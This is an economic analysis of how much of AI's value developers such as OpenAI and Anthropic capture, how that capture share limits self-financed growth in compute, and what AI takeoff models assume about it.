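SemiAnalysis has a stronger case with services that households buy. Legal advice, unlike screws, has no unit to count, so statisticians estimate its quantity by dividing lawyers' receipts by an index of legal prices. Suppose lawyers write 100 simple wills at $150 each and 10 complicated ones at $1,500, for receipts of $30,000. People then write the simple ones with AI for 50 cents each, so lawyers' receipts drop to $15,000 and developers receive $50. If the price index follows lawyers' fees for each kind of will, the statistics will show the output of legal services halving, although people have as many wills as before.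 If the index instead follows the average price lawyers charge for a will, it will rise sharply.

AI also does work that nobody would have paid a person to do. In another of SemiAnalysis's examples, the cost of a literature review falls from $2,000 to $2, and people start requesting one before every project. Each extra review is worth at least $2 to the person who orders it, but probably much less than $2,000, since they did without it at that price. The payment doesn't measure any value above $2.

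None of this shows how large the missing output is. SemiAnalysis estimates that current AI could substantially help with or take over tasks that cost employers about $1.5 trillion in wages. It counts a task only if there is evidence that companies already use AI for such work, and it warns that the total measures exposed labor, not missing output. Most of the evidence it collected shows AI helping workers rather than replacing them. Dividing developers' revenue by $1.5 trillion therefore would not give the share of value they capture.

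SemiAnalysis finds a hint that GDP is missing some software output. In March 2026, computing and mathematical work accounted for 37% of tokens in Anthropic's data on Claude use, yet software investment was adding no more to US GDP than its earlier trend implied. This could be because GDP misses some of the value, or because much of the new code isn't worth much.

### Developers' revenue, losses and cash

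Developers' results are far easier to observe, although those of OpenAI, which has not yet sold shares to the public, come mostly from leaks. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) collects several newspapers' reports on OpenAI's third quarter. Revenue was $10 billion, up almost 50% from the second quarter and nearly triple that of a year earlier. The adjusted operating loss rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, but fell from $1.50 to $1.09 per dollar of revenue.

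The adjusted figure leaves out share-based pay. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that this pay cost another $2.6 billion. Adding it gives $13.5 billion. Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (2026) cites a Financial Times report of an operating loss of the same amount.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2025 | $13.1 billion | $4.6 billion |
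| Operating loss, 2025 | about $21 billion | $8.1 billion |
| Net loss, 2025 | about $38.5 billion | $42.0 billion |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10.0 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Operating loss, third quarter of 2026 | $13.5 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Adjusted operating result, third quarter of 2026 | −$10.9 billion | +$2.5 billion |

OpenAI's net loss for 2025 comes from audited accounts that Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified (*OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, 2026). OpenAI spent $34 billion and had revenue of $13.1 billion, so its operating loss was about $21 billion, the figure in the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). Other items account for the remaining $17 billion or so of the net loss.

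Cash flow matters more for whether developers can fund their own reinvestment, and the two companies differ even more on this measure. OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). Anthropic's operations used $2.6 billion of cash in 2025 but generated $6.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026. About $2.7 billion of that came in the third quarter, despite an operating loss that included large noncash costs.

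The $45 billion includes spending on training compute, so OpenAI may still have some of its own cash to reinvest. But investors and lenders are paying for much of its growth.

That growth has recently stalled. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue had not changed in two months and that quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its projections.

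### Anthropic's $42 billion loss

Anthropic's net loss for 2025 was about nine times its revenue. Reuters found that about $34 billion of the loss was an accounting charge on financing that could convert into shares (cited in Dina, 2026, *'We must pay Google the difference'*). The operating loss, which excludes that charge, was $8.06 billion.

The charge works the same way as the one behind most of Anthropic's losses in 2026. Suppose an investor lends a company $1 billion and may later take 10 million shares instead of repayment. If each share rises from $100 to $400, the company owes shares worth $4 billion. Its accounts show a $3 billion loss, but it has paid nothing. The existing shareholders bear the cost, because they will own a smaller part of a company that has become more valuable. The $42 billion therefore doesn't indicate how much cash Anthropic had for compute.

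The operating loss was a problem, however. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, far more than its revenue, and nearly a quarter of that revenue came from two customers.

### Why OpenAI's run rate fell from $70 billion to $50 billion

In September 2026, news organizations widely reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was $70 billion. In October the figure was $50 billion. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explains that the difference came from how the company counted sales through partners, not from a loss of sales.

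Anthropic counts the full price of such sales as revenue (gross counting), while OpenAI counts only its own share of certain partner sales (net counting). Both methods comply with US accounting rules. The choice depends on factors such as who controls the customer relationship and who is responsible for delivering the service. The $70 billion figure was an attempt to restate OpenAI's revenue using Anthropic's method, because investors wanted to compare the two companies.

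The accounting method makes a larger difference for OpenAI than for Anthropic. Going from gross to net removes 29% of OpenAI's run rate. For Anthropic, it removes cloud companies' fees, which were 7.6% of revenue in 2025 by Peterson's figures. If these proportions held in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion and OpenAI's about $14 billion gross, or $15.7 billion and $10 billion net. Anthropic was ahead either way, but its lead was about twice as large by the net method.

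Industry totals often mix the two methods. Epoch AI estimated in August that Anthropic and OpenAI had a combined run rate of $105 billion, with $65 billion from Anthropic and more than $40 billion from OpenAI.

### A rough capture share for American consumers

An estimate of the share of value that AI developers capture is meaningful only if the revenue and the value created cover the same people, period and kind of use. In published comparisons, the two usually don't match on at least one of these.

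Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the $172 billion with $14.2 billion of revenue. The first figure is for the US in early 2026, while the second is the research firm Gartner's July 2025 forecast of worldwide revenue for that year. Collis, one of the researchers, had earlier compared $97 billion of US consumer surplus in 2024 with about $7 billion of US revenue and concluded that consumers received 93% of the gains. Both of those figures cover the same country and year, but the revenue is not limited to consumers. Stevenc81 argues the opposite, that revenue in 2025 was two and a half times the consumer surplus. But $37 billion of the $49 billion of revenue in that calculation came from businesses, and the surplus figure leaves out what businesses gained.

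Surplus and spending can be matched more closely for American consumers in 2025. The July 2025 survey gives a surplus of $116 billion, and Stevenc81 puts consumers' spending on AI subscriptions that year at roughly $12 billion. Together, these imply that AI created about $128 billion in value, of which developers captured about 9%.

The table shows how the result changes when some of the doubtful assumptions are varied. The halved spending and the one-third share for work use are only illustrations.

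| Assumption | Consumer surplus | Subscription spending | Capture share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both figures as published | $116 billion | $12 billion | 9% |
| Only half of the spending was American | $116 billion | $6 billion | 5% |
| One third of the surplus came from work use, and is excluded | $77 billion | $12 billion | 13% |
| Surplus as corrected by stevenc81 | $20 billion | $12 billion | 38% |

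The second row matters because stevenc81 gives no source for the $12 billion and does not show that all of it was spent in the US. The last row matters most. If people would pay only a fraction of what they say they would need to receive to give up AI, developers already capture a large part of what it is worth to consumers. On the other hand, the surplus is too low in one respect, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted only users aged 18 to 64, while the revenue includes subscriptions from teenagers and older people.

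OpenAI's figures for 2026 allow a partial check. Its revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of September, and 金融界 reports that businesses were providing more than half of its revenue by early November. Consumers worldwide were therefore paying OpenAI at most about $25 billion a year. Even if all of them were American, that would be 12% of the value created, counting both their payments and the July 2026 surplus of $183 billion. OpenAI's true US share must be lower, but other developers also have paying consumers. This check relies on the same kind of survey, so it can't rule out the 38%.

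A share of 5% to 15% is thus reasonable for consumers if the surveys are accurate, but it could be several times higher if they are not. This range counts only subscriptions. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* that OpenAI's advertising business had reached a run rate of $1 billion by August, which would raise the share only slightly.

No similar estimate exists for businesses, although they now provide most of OpenAI's revenue and buy most of the coding work on which Anthropic's growth depends. Their payments show only that they expect to gain at least as much as they spend. Trials could provide better estimates for individual jobs if researchers also recorded what the firm paid for the AI. Suppose a support agent costs an employer $4,000 a month and an AI assistant raises the agent's output by 15%. If the employer needs the extra output, it is worth $600 a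 month. If the assistant costs $60 a month and half of that goes to the model's developer, the developer captures $30, or 5% of the value.

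## How the capture share changes the growth of a self-financing compute loop

A developer that pays for compute out of its sales can grow only as fast as its existing compute brings in spare cash. A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how strongly this growth depends on the capture share.

### A model of the loop

Measure a developer's compute by what it cost to buy. Each dollar of compute creates v dollars of value a year, and the developer captures a share k of that value as revenue. Running costs, such as electricity and salaries, are c dollars a year per dollar of compute. The developer spends a fraction r of the remaining cash on more compute, and a fraction d of its compute wears out each year. Its compute then grows at the rate

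g = r × (k × v − c) − d

Suppose v is 4, c is 0.5, r is 0.8 and d is 0.2. A developer that captured all of the value would earn $4 a year on each dollar of compute and have $3.50 left after running costs. It would spend $2.80 of that on new compute and lose 20 cents' worth of compute to wear, so g would be 2.6 a year. Because new compute starts earning at once in this model, growth compounds continuously, and a rate of 2.6 multiplies compute by more than 13 in a year. The doubling time in years is 0.69 divided by g.

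| Capture share | Yearly revenue per dollar of compute | Growth rate per year | Compute after one year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $4.00 | 2.6 | 13.5 times | about 3 months |
| 50% | $2.00 | 1.0 | 2.7 times | about 8 months |
| 25% | $1.00 | 0.2 | 1.2 times | about 3.5 years |
| 18.75% | $0.75 | 0 | unchanged | never |
| 15% | $0.60 | −0.12 | 0.9 times | never |

The loop stalls when the developer can only just replace the compute that wears out. Setting g to zero gives the break-even capture share:

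k* = (c + d/r) / v

In the example this is 0.75 / 4, or 18.75%. A developer that captures between 12.5% and 18.75% can pay its running costs but can't replace everything that wears out, so its compute slowly shrinks. Below 12.5% it can't pay its running costs without outside money.

Growth falls faster than the capture share because running costs and wear stay the same when revenue falls. The developer needs 75 cents of revenue per dollar of compute just to stand still, and only revenue above that produces growth. When the capture share drops from 100% to 50%, this extra revenue falls from $3.25 to $1.25, or by 62%. When the share drops from 50% to 25%, the extra revenue falls to 25 cents, or by another 80%. The growth equation can be rewritten to show this directly:

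g = r × v × (k − k*)

Small changes in capture share affect growth most near the break-even point. Losing one percentage point of capture share reduces growth by about 1% for a developer that captures all the value it creates, but by 16% for one that captures a quarter of it.

### If the value of extra compute falls

The model holds v constant, which assumes that whenever the developer doubles its compute, customers want twice as much AI work and value it as highly as before. If demand did not grow, the developer would have to cut its prices to sell the extra work.

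A single seller facing a price elasticity of 2 captures half of the value at any price. If demand at each price stays the same, doubling the amount of work sold lowers the price by 29%. Revenue per dollar of compute falls from $2 to the break-even level of 75 cents once the developer has about seven times its initial compute. The loop then stalls, although the capture share is still 50%.

Better models can increase demand by doing more valuable work, and a higher v helps growth as much as a higher k. A developer that captures 5% of $40 in value earns the same $2 as one that captures 50% of $4, and its compute grows just as fast. With v at 40, the break-even share is below 2%. A loop with a low capture share can therefore keep growing if each dollar of compute creates enough value.

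OpenAI relies on this kind of growth in demand. On July 30, 2026, it cut the price of its small model GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) argues that cheaper AI makes more work worth doing. At a fifth of the old price, a dollar of compute brings in as much revenue as before only if it does five times as much paid work. OpenAI also reported that one of its larger models had helped reduce serving costs by 20%, which lets the same budget handle 25% more work. That is far short of five times, though Luna's own costs may have fallen further. If Luna did reach five times the paid work per dollar of compute, OpenAI could capture a smaller share of the value and still grow as fast.

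### If compute takes time to arrive

New compute takes time to start earning revenue. Anthropic contracts for it 12 to 18 months ahead, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that developers' data centers typically take a couple of years to build.

Suppose the developer pays for its compute one year before it can use it. The compute that arrives today was then paid for out of last year's cash, when the developer was smaller. The growth rate becomes the value of g that satisfies

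g + d = r × (k × v − c) × e^(−g)

In the example, the delay cuts growth from 2.6 to 0.92 at full capture, from 1.0 to 0.52 at one half, and from 0.2 to 0.15 at one quarter. With the delay, raising the capture share from 25% to 100% makes growth about six times as fast, compared with 13 times without it. The break-even share is still 18.75%, because a developer that isn't growing had the same amount of cash last year as this year.

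### Supplier markups

To add supplier markups to the model, let m be the new price of compute divided by the old one. If other costs stay the same, then

g = r × (k × v − c) / m − d

If the price of compute doubles, growth falls to 1.2 for a developer that captures all of the value it creates, to 0.4 for one that captures half, and to zero for one that captures a quarter. A developer that captures a quarter could double its compute every 3.5 years at the old price, but at the new price it can only replace the compute that wears out.

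Developers can avoid part of the markup by using chips from suppliers that charge less. The analyst Rasgon, quoted in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, calculates that the same capital buys nearly 19% more server racks when the chip designer earns a margin of around 50%, as is common for custom chips, instead of Nvidia's margin of about 75%. In the model, 19% more compute per dollar raises growth by a fifth if developers capture all the value they create, and by almost two fifths if they capture a quarter of it.

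Google saves more because it designs its own chips and owns its data centers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) suggests, based on SemiAnalysis estimates, that Google DeepMind pays less than half as much for compute as a company that rents Nvidia chips from a cloud provider. In the model, at a capture share of one quarter, halving the price of compute triples growth from 0.2 to 0.6.

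OpenAI has designed a chip called Jalapeño for running finished models. According to *The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026), the chip's peak output per watt was 1.5 to 1.9 times that of the commercial systems OpenAI tested it against. OpenAI plans to start using it by the end of 2026, so it has not yet affected the company's costs much.

The markup that chip makers and cloud companies charge can slow one developer's loop without slowing the growth of AI compute as a whole. If they spend the profit on factories and data centers, the industry's growth depends on the share of value that they and the developers capture together. If they pay the profit out to shareholders instead, less money is left for new compute.

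### Compute for research

Developers use much of their compute to train and test new models, and this part earns nothing directly. If a fraction s of the compute serves customers,

g = r × (s × k × v − c) − d

Using half of the compute for research has the same effect as halving the capture share. Growth falls to 1.0 at full capture and 0.2 at half capture. At one-quarter capture, the developer's compute shrinks by about a fifth each year. The break-even capture share doubles to 37.5%.

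This is a realistic proportion, since Epoch AI estimates that research and development took about half of OpenAI's compute spending in 2025. For that much research not to slow growth, each dollar of compute that serves customers must earn at least twice as much as it would have without the research. This is possible even if the developer's revenue per dollar of compute never rises, because research may keep k from collapsing. A developer that stops improving its models soon loses customers to rivals.

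### OpenAI's compute and revenue from 2023 to 2025

k and v are each hard to observe, but growth depends only on their product, which is revenue per dollar of compute, and OpenAI has published enough to estimate it. Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, wrote in January 2026 that the company's revenue "directly tracks available compute" and gave the following figures.

| End of year | Compute | Revenue run rate | Revenue per gigawatt |
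|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 gigawatts | $2 billion | $10 billion |
| 2024 | 0.6 gigawatts | $6 billion | $10 billion |
| 2025 | about 1.9 gigawatts | more than $20 billion | about $10.5 billion |

Actual revenue gives nearly the same result. TechSpot reports that OpenAI's revenue was $3.7 billion in 2024 and $13.07 billion in 2025. Dividing each year's revenue by the average of OpenAI's compute at the start and end of that year gives $9.3 billion and $10.5 billion per gigawatt.

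Gigawatts measure electric power, and newer chips do more computing per gigawatt. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Over those two years, revenue per H100 equivalent fell 40%, from about $20,000 to $12,000. But AI chips have become roughly 30% more cost-effective each year, so the same amount of computing costs about 40% less after two years. Revenue per dollar of compute thus seems to have stayed fairly constant while OpenAI's compute grew almost tenfold in gigawatts, as the model assumes.

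The figures do not prove that more compute caused the higher revenue. Friar believes OpenAI would have grown faster with more compute, and a shortage of chips makes this plausible. But compute and revenue would also rise together if investors and suppliers provided compute in proportion to OpenAI's sales.

### What a gigawatt costs

Nishball and colleagues put the capital cost of Nvidia's GB300 system at $37.40 per watt, or about $37 billion per gigawatt. With annual revenue of $10 billion per gigawatt, OpenAI could have grown its compute by only about 27% a year even if it had spent all its revenue on compute and had no other costs, but its compute actually tripled each year.

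Nishball and colleagues compare the $37 billion estimate with the server costs of other systems, so it appears to cover only servers and their networking. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a typical total of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. Of this, $30 billion is for computing hardware and $14 billion is for everything else, including land, construction, and electrical and cooling equipment. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Data Centers Could Cost $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports that the manufacturer Foxconn estimates up to $47 billion for data centers with Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin system. Parekh uses $50 billion or more as a rule of thumb. At $44–50 billion per gigawatt, all of OpenAI's revenue would have paid for growth of 20% to 23% a year.

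These estimates are not fully independent, since Epoch AI's *AI datacenter cost breakdown* relies on SemiAnalysis for the cost of servers and networks. Epoch AI also gives a lower cost of about $30 billion per gigawatt of total facility power, which includes power for cooling and other overheads. That cost would allow growth of 33%. But Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's figures most likely count only the power of the computing equipment, so $44 billion is the better match.

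At that cost, OpenAI earned about 23 cents a year per dollar of compute, far below the 75 cents needed to break even in the invented example. But the example's running costs are high because they include staff and other expenses. Electricity for a gigawatt costs about $1.3 billion a year, or 3 cents per dollar of compute. If compute also loses a fifth of its capacity each year, electricity and replacement together cost 23 cents. A self-financed OpenAI could therefore have kept its compute roughly constant only if it had no employees or other costs.

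OpenAI's compute may still have created a lot of value. If OpenAI captured 5% to 15% of the value it created, the range that surveys of American consumers suggest, each dollar of its compute created roughly $1.50 to $4.50 of value a year. The example's v of 4 is within that dollar range, but its capture shares of 25% to 100% are much higher than the surveys suggest.

### Why compute tripled anyway

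OpenAI mostly rents its compute, so other companies paid for the chips and buildings up front. Epoch AI notes that cloud partners own virtually all the compute OpenAI and Anthropic use. At $44 billion per gigawatt, the 1.3 gigawatts OpenAI added in 2025 would have cost about $57 billion to build. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion that year to rent its entire fleet, up from $6.8 billion in 2024. The accounts Zitron obtained are consistent with this figure. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute.

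Renting changes how the capture share affects growth. A developer that buys compute has to accumulate $44 billion before it can add a gigawatt. If it rents instead, it can expand as fast as customer demand and chip supply allow, provided each new gigawatt soon brings in more than the rent and other costs. If a gigawatt brings in less than it costs, expanding adds to the developer's losses.

In 2025, OpenAI paid about $13 billion in rent per gigawatt of compute and took in about $10 billion in revenue per gigawatt. The shortfall came from research, because the half of its compute that served customers cost about $8 billion in total and brought in $13 billion, before other expenses.

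A renter usually pays some cash in advance. The typical rental deal that Nishball and colleagues describe lasts five years and requires a 15% prepayment. If that is 15% of the whole contract, a gigawatt at $13 billion a year requires just under $10 billion up front. This is less than a quarter of the cost of building it, so the same cash initially secures more than four times as much capacity. Over the five years, though, the renter pays $65 billion. Building the gigawatt and supplying it with electricity would cost about $50 billion, and the owner would still have the building at the end.

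Long rental contracts also make it harder to cut costs if the capture share falls. In the model, a developer below the break-even point can let its compute wear out, but a developer that rents has to keep paying. Tully lists seven infrastructure agreements worth a total of $630 billion in Anthropic's first public filing, and reports that Anthropic can't cancel 70% of them by value. Some of Anthropic's power and data center agreements last 20 years, although its equipment leases with the chip company Broadcom last five, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026).

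Data center owners can borrow against these promises, as mall owners borrow against signed leases. They will keep building for AI developers only if they and their lenders expect those developers to earn enough to pay rent for many years. Renting therefore makes an AI developer less dependent on this year's sales and more dependent on later ones.

Anthropic has begun to take on more of an owner's role in its compute. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes a program, Anthropic Direct, in which partners provide the land, power and buildings and Anthropic leases the computing equipment itself. The lease payments come to $125.2 billion over five years, excluding interest. Anthropic expects the program to save money in the long run and to supply a growing part of its compute.

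### The loop in 2026

Anthropic's revenue overtook its compute costs in 2026. In 2025 it spent $1.60 on compute and infrastructure for each dollar of revenue, by Global Data Center Hub's figures, and in the first half of 2026 it spent 55 cents. Anthropic tracks revenue per dollar of compute cost, which rose from $0.69 in the last quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, then fell to about $1.70 in the third quarter.

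These ratios use a year's rent, so they can't show whether Anthropic could afford to buy its compute. Comparing its revenue with the purchase price requires its capacity in gigawatts, which outsiders have to estimate. An OpenAI memo put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Anthropic's run rate was $9 billion at the time, or $6.4 billion per gigawatt. The table for late 2026 uses OpenAI's run rate at the end of November, as reported by EconoTimes, and Sacra's estimate of Anthropic's at the end of October. The table's capacity figures are third-party forecasts that Epoch AI cited in May.

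| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue run rate | $50 billion | $80 billion |
| Compute at the end of 2026 (forecast) | 5–6 gigawatts | 5–6 gigawatts |
| Revenue per gigawatt | $8–10 billion | $13–16 billion |
| Yearly growth if all revenue bought compute at $47 billion per gigawatt | 18–21% | 28–34% |
| Forecast compute as a multiple of the end-2025 level | 2.6–3.2 times | 3.6–4.3 times |

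The companies count revenue differently, but this distorts the comparison less than one might expect. Anthropic pays for the compute behind its sales through cloud marketplaces. Before 2026, OpenAI did not pay for the compute behind Microsoft's sales of its models, and its gigawatt figures probably exclude that compute.

The table may still understate Anthropic's revenue per gigawatt, because it divides October sales by the capacity expected in December. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, quoted in *Revenue per megawatt*, put the cost of compute at $10 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt a year. Multiplying that by the third-quarter ratio of 1.7 gives another estimate of revenue, $17 billion to $26 billion per gigawatt. Spending all of it on compute would pay for growth of 36% to 55% a year. That is a large improvement on OpenAI's position in 2025, but still far too slow to triple compute in a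 year.

Patel also said that Anthropic's revenue had gone as high as $50 billion per gigawatt. He seems to mean only the compute that serves customers, since he added that Anthropic can spend the resulting profit on training. Suppose a gigawatt rents for $12.5 billion a year and brings in $50 billion. Ignoring other costs, that revenue covers the gigawatt's own rent and three gigawatts of research compute. If the developer captured half as much of the value, the $25 billion in revenue would cover only one gigawatt of research compute. If it captured a quarter as much, revenue would cover none. Research compute therefore also falls faster than the capture share.

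Across all four gigawatts in this example, the developer earns an average of $12.5 billion per gigawatt, which is what the compute costs. A developer can thus have low revenue per gigawatt because it chose to do a lot of research, even when its sales to customers are very profitable.

Anthropic's actual cash flow supports a more cautious estimate. Its operations generated $6.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026, after the cost of rented compute. At $47 billion per gigawatt, this would buy 0.14 gigawatts, a tenth of the capacity Anthropic had at the start of the year. The same money would instead rent roughly another half a gigawatt for one year.

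OpenAI is further from financing its own growth. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. Its revenue did not reach that yearly pace until the fall, and then stopped growing. OpenAI expects the balance to improve. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reports that a July investor presentation projected $856 billion in compute spending and $278 billion in cash burn. If both figures cover the same years, OpenAI expects its revenue to cover all its other costs and about two thirds of its compute. That projection is now less convincing because OpenAI's recent results have fallen short of its forecasts.

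Even a developer with much more cash could not keep buying compute at today's prices indefinitely. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15% to 20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started at 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's total tripled, their share would double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% in five. With little compute left to bid away from other users, the two companies could then grow theirs only about as fast as the world's supply.

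To keep quadrupling developers' compute at that point, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth. Until factories could expand, a higher capture share would mostly give developers more money to bid for the same chips, and much of that money would go to suppliers through higher prices.

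## What takeoff models assume about capture

Every model of AI takeoff speed needs some rule for how much compute there will be. One objection to these models is that they assume developers capture all the value AI creates and can spend it on more compute. A model that assumed this would predict much faster growth than developers could finance if they captured 5% or 15% of the value.

The objection applies best to Epoch AI's GATE model, though only partly even there. Other models assume a growth rate for compute, hold compute constant, or tie it to total output without specifying who receives the money.

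### Fixed growth rates in Davidson's model

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) gives a median estimate of about three years to get from AI that could automate 20% of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. Davidson's best guess is that training the more capable AI takes 10,000 times as much "effective compute" as training the less capable one. Effective compute is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it, so it grows with better algorithms, better chips and more spending.

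In Davidson's model, governments and large technology companies "wake up" to AI's potential when it could automate 6% of tasks, and investment then starts to grow at new rates that Davidson chose.

| What grows after the wake-up | Doubling time | Basis for the rate |
|---|---|---|
| World spending on chips | About 3 years | TSMC's growth, wartime munitions production, the time it takes to build a chip factory |
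| Share of the world's chips used in the largest training run | 8 to 12 months | Growth from 2012 to 2018, reduced to allow for engineering problems |
| Spending on hardware research | About 4 years | Past growth in hardware research, and in US defense and space research after the Second World War |
| Spending on software research | Just under 3 years | Slightly faster than recent growth |

World spending on chips can grow this way until it reaches 10% of world output, and the largest training run can use up to about 10% of the world's compute.

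Davidson notes that the money could come from AI companies' revenue or from outside investors impressed by demonstrations, but does not model either in detail. *Takeoff speeds report*, the full version of the study, assumes that the world's ability to design and make chips, rather than buyers' willingness to pay, limits growth after the wake-up. It also ignores the rise in chip prices that such strong demand would cause.

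The model does include one link from AI's value to compute. Automation raises GDP, and spending on training rises with it. If GDP growth increases from 3% to 7% a year, training spending also grows four percentage points faster. In effect, a share of the whole economy's income funds training, regardless of who earned it.

None of this requires developers to capture all the value they create. Workers earn about half of the world's output of roughly $100 trillion, so by Davidson's arithmetic, automating 6% of tasks is worth about $3 trillion a year. When Davidson wrote, the semiconductor industry had annual sales of $550 billion, mostly for uses other than AI. Even if AI had needed all those chips, they would have cost only 18% of the $3 trillion. But the $3 trillion is what AI could add if firms used it wherever it was profitable, and the model leaves out delays in adoption.

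In reply to a reader's questions, Davidson called the lack of profit incentives in his takeoff model "a significant weakness". He wrote that takeoff could be slower if AI companies failed to capture the value they create and couldn't raise the money for training runs costing much more than, say, $5 billion.

In a simplified version of the model, which leaves out AI's own help with research, takeoff lasts about eight years if spending on the largest training run keeps growing and about 13 years if it stops. In the eight-year case, using a larger share of the world's chips makes the largest training run 10 times as big. The remaining factor of 1,000 comes from better algorithms, better chips and more chips, which together multiply effective compute by about 2.5 a year. In the 13-year case, growth comes only from better algorithms and better chips, which multiply effective compute by about 2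 a year.

### Models that take compute as given

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025), from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, treats compute as an input whose growth may slow as chip production, investment or energy supply reaches its limits. It does not model chip production or AI's automation of the general economy, so higher AI sales cannot fund more compute within the model.

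Capture could still matter for some of the outcomes the model simulates. In some runs, AI that has fully automated AI research reaches superintelligence within months. The fastest of these runs usually need no extra compute, because the AI keeps getting better at choosing and interpreting experiments. In other runs, progress stalls until more compute arrives, so it matters who can pay for it. Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, judged the chance of getting from fully automated coding to superintelligence within three years to be 60%, higher than the model's 43%, partly because the model leaves out economic effects.

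The same document describes a separate forecasting method that comes closer to assuming full capture. It extrapolates AI companies' revenue until it makes up most of world GDP. Starting from about $20 billion and growing 4.1-fold a year, revenue would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031. But if developers received only a tenth of the value, AI would already be doing $100 trillion worth of work when their revenue was $10 trillion, which the same trend reaches about 20 months earlier. So if capture were low and revenue kept to its trend, this forecast would be too late. The AI Futures Project gives the method some weight but prefers to extrapolate AI's abilities, partly because revenue trends change often.

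*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) simplifies further by holding compute constant. The amount of AI labor doing research is compute, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, A. Efficiency then improves at the rate

growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

Here δ is a constant, λ measures how strongly extra research labor speeds up progress, and β measures how much harder progress becomes as algorithms improve. If λ is greater than β, each improvement makes the next one come faster even if the developer buys no more chips. With λ at 0.5, doubling compute would speed up progress by 41% but would not change whether progress accelerates. The model can therefore predict whether progress accelerates without an assumption about capture.

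### Models in which output pays for compute

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, begin with constant compute and later let AI's output pay for more. They want to know when progress in algorithms would keep accelerating without growth in outside inputs such as human researchers. With the economic effects included, this happens if

research loop + training loop + research compute loop > 1

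Each term measures how strongly an improvement feeds back into further improvement. In the research loop, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. In the training loop, more capable AI raises output, which pays for more training compute and data. In the research compute loop, higher output also pays for compute to run experiments and AI researchers.

Cunningham and colleagues assume that investment in compute rises in proportion to output. This requires developers to capture a constant share of output, which is a weaker assumption than capturing all of it. Suppose the three terms are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, which add up to 1.1, so progress accelerates. If developers can invest only 5% of AI's output, the sum is still 1.1, because a 10% rise in output still raises investment by 10%. But if the captured share shrinks as output grows, so that a 10% rise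 in output raises investment by only 5%, the two terms that depend on money (0.3 and 0.2) halve. The sum then falls to 0.85, and progress no longer accelerates by itself.

A low but steady share therefore slows this loop without stopping it. For a real developer, a low share could stop the loop, because the condition leaves out running costs and the cost of replacing worn-out chips. The growth equation for a self-financing loop includes both.

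The output in the model can be GDP or a single company's revenue. If it is GDP, the model only works if the developers' share holds steady as AI's contribution grows. If it is revenue, competition matters at an earlier step, because an improvement that rivals match immediately may bring in no extra revenue.

Cunningham and colleagues leave the economic loops out when they fit their model to data, for simplicity and because they expect the larger ones to be slower. Their result therefore does not depend on how much value developers capture. They measure AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. Progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has added about 9% since coding agents appeared, and that the effect has been growing.

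*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) also includes a loop in which "higher output finances further research". In one of its simulations, fully automating software research and 5% of other sectors makes growth explode within six years. Higher output can finance research only if the people who receive it pay for research, directly or through investors. If users receive most of it as cheaper services, they may spend the savings on something else.

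*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) does account for capture. It defines profit as the price of AI's output times its quantity, minus operating expenses and purchases of compute, power and data. Companies reinvest some fraction of the profit and pay out the rest. If AI does twice as much work at half the price, revenue stays the same however much users gain. The price of compute also rises as companies order more of it, so some of the money can go to suppliers.

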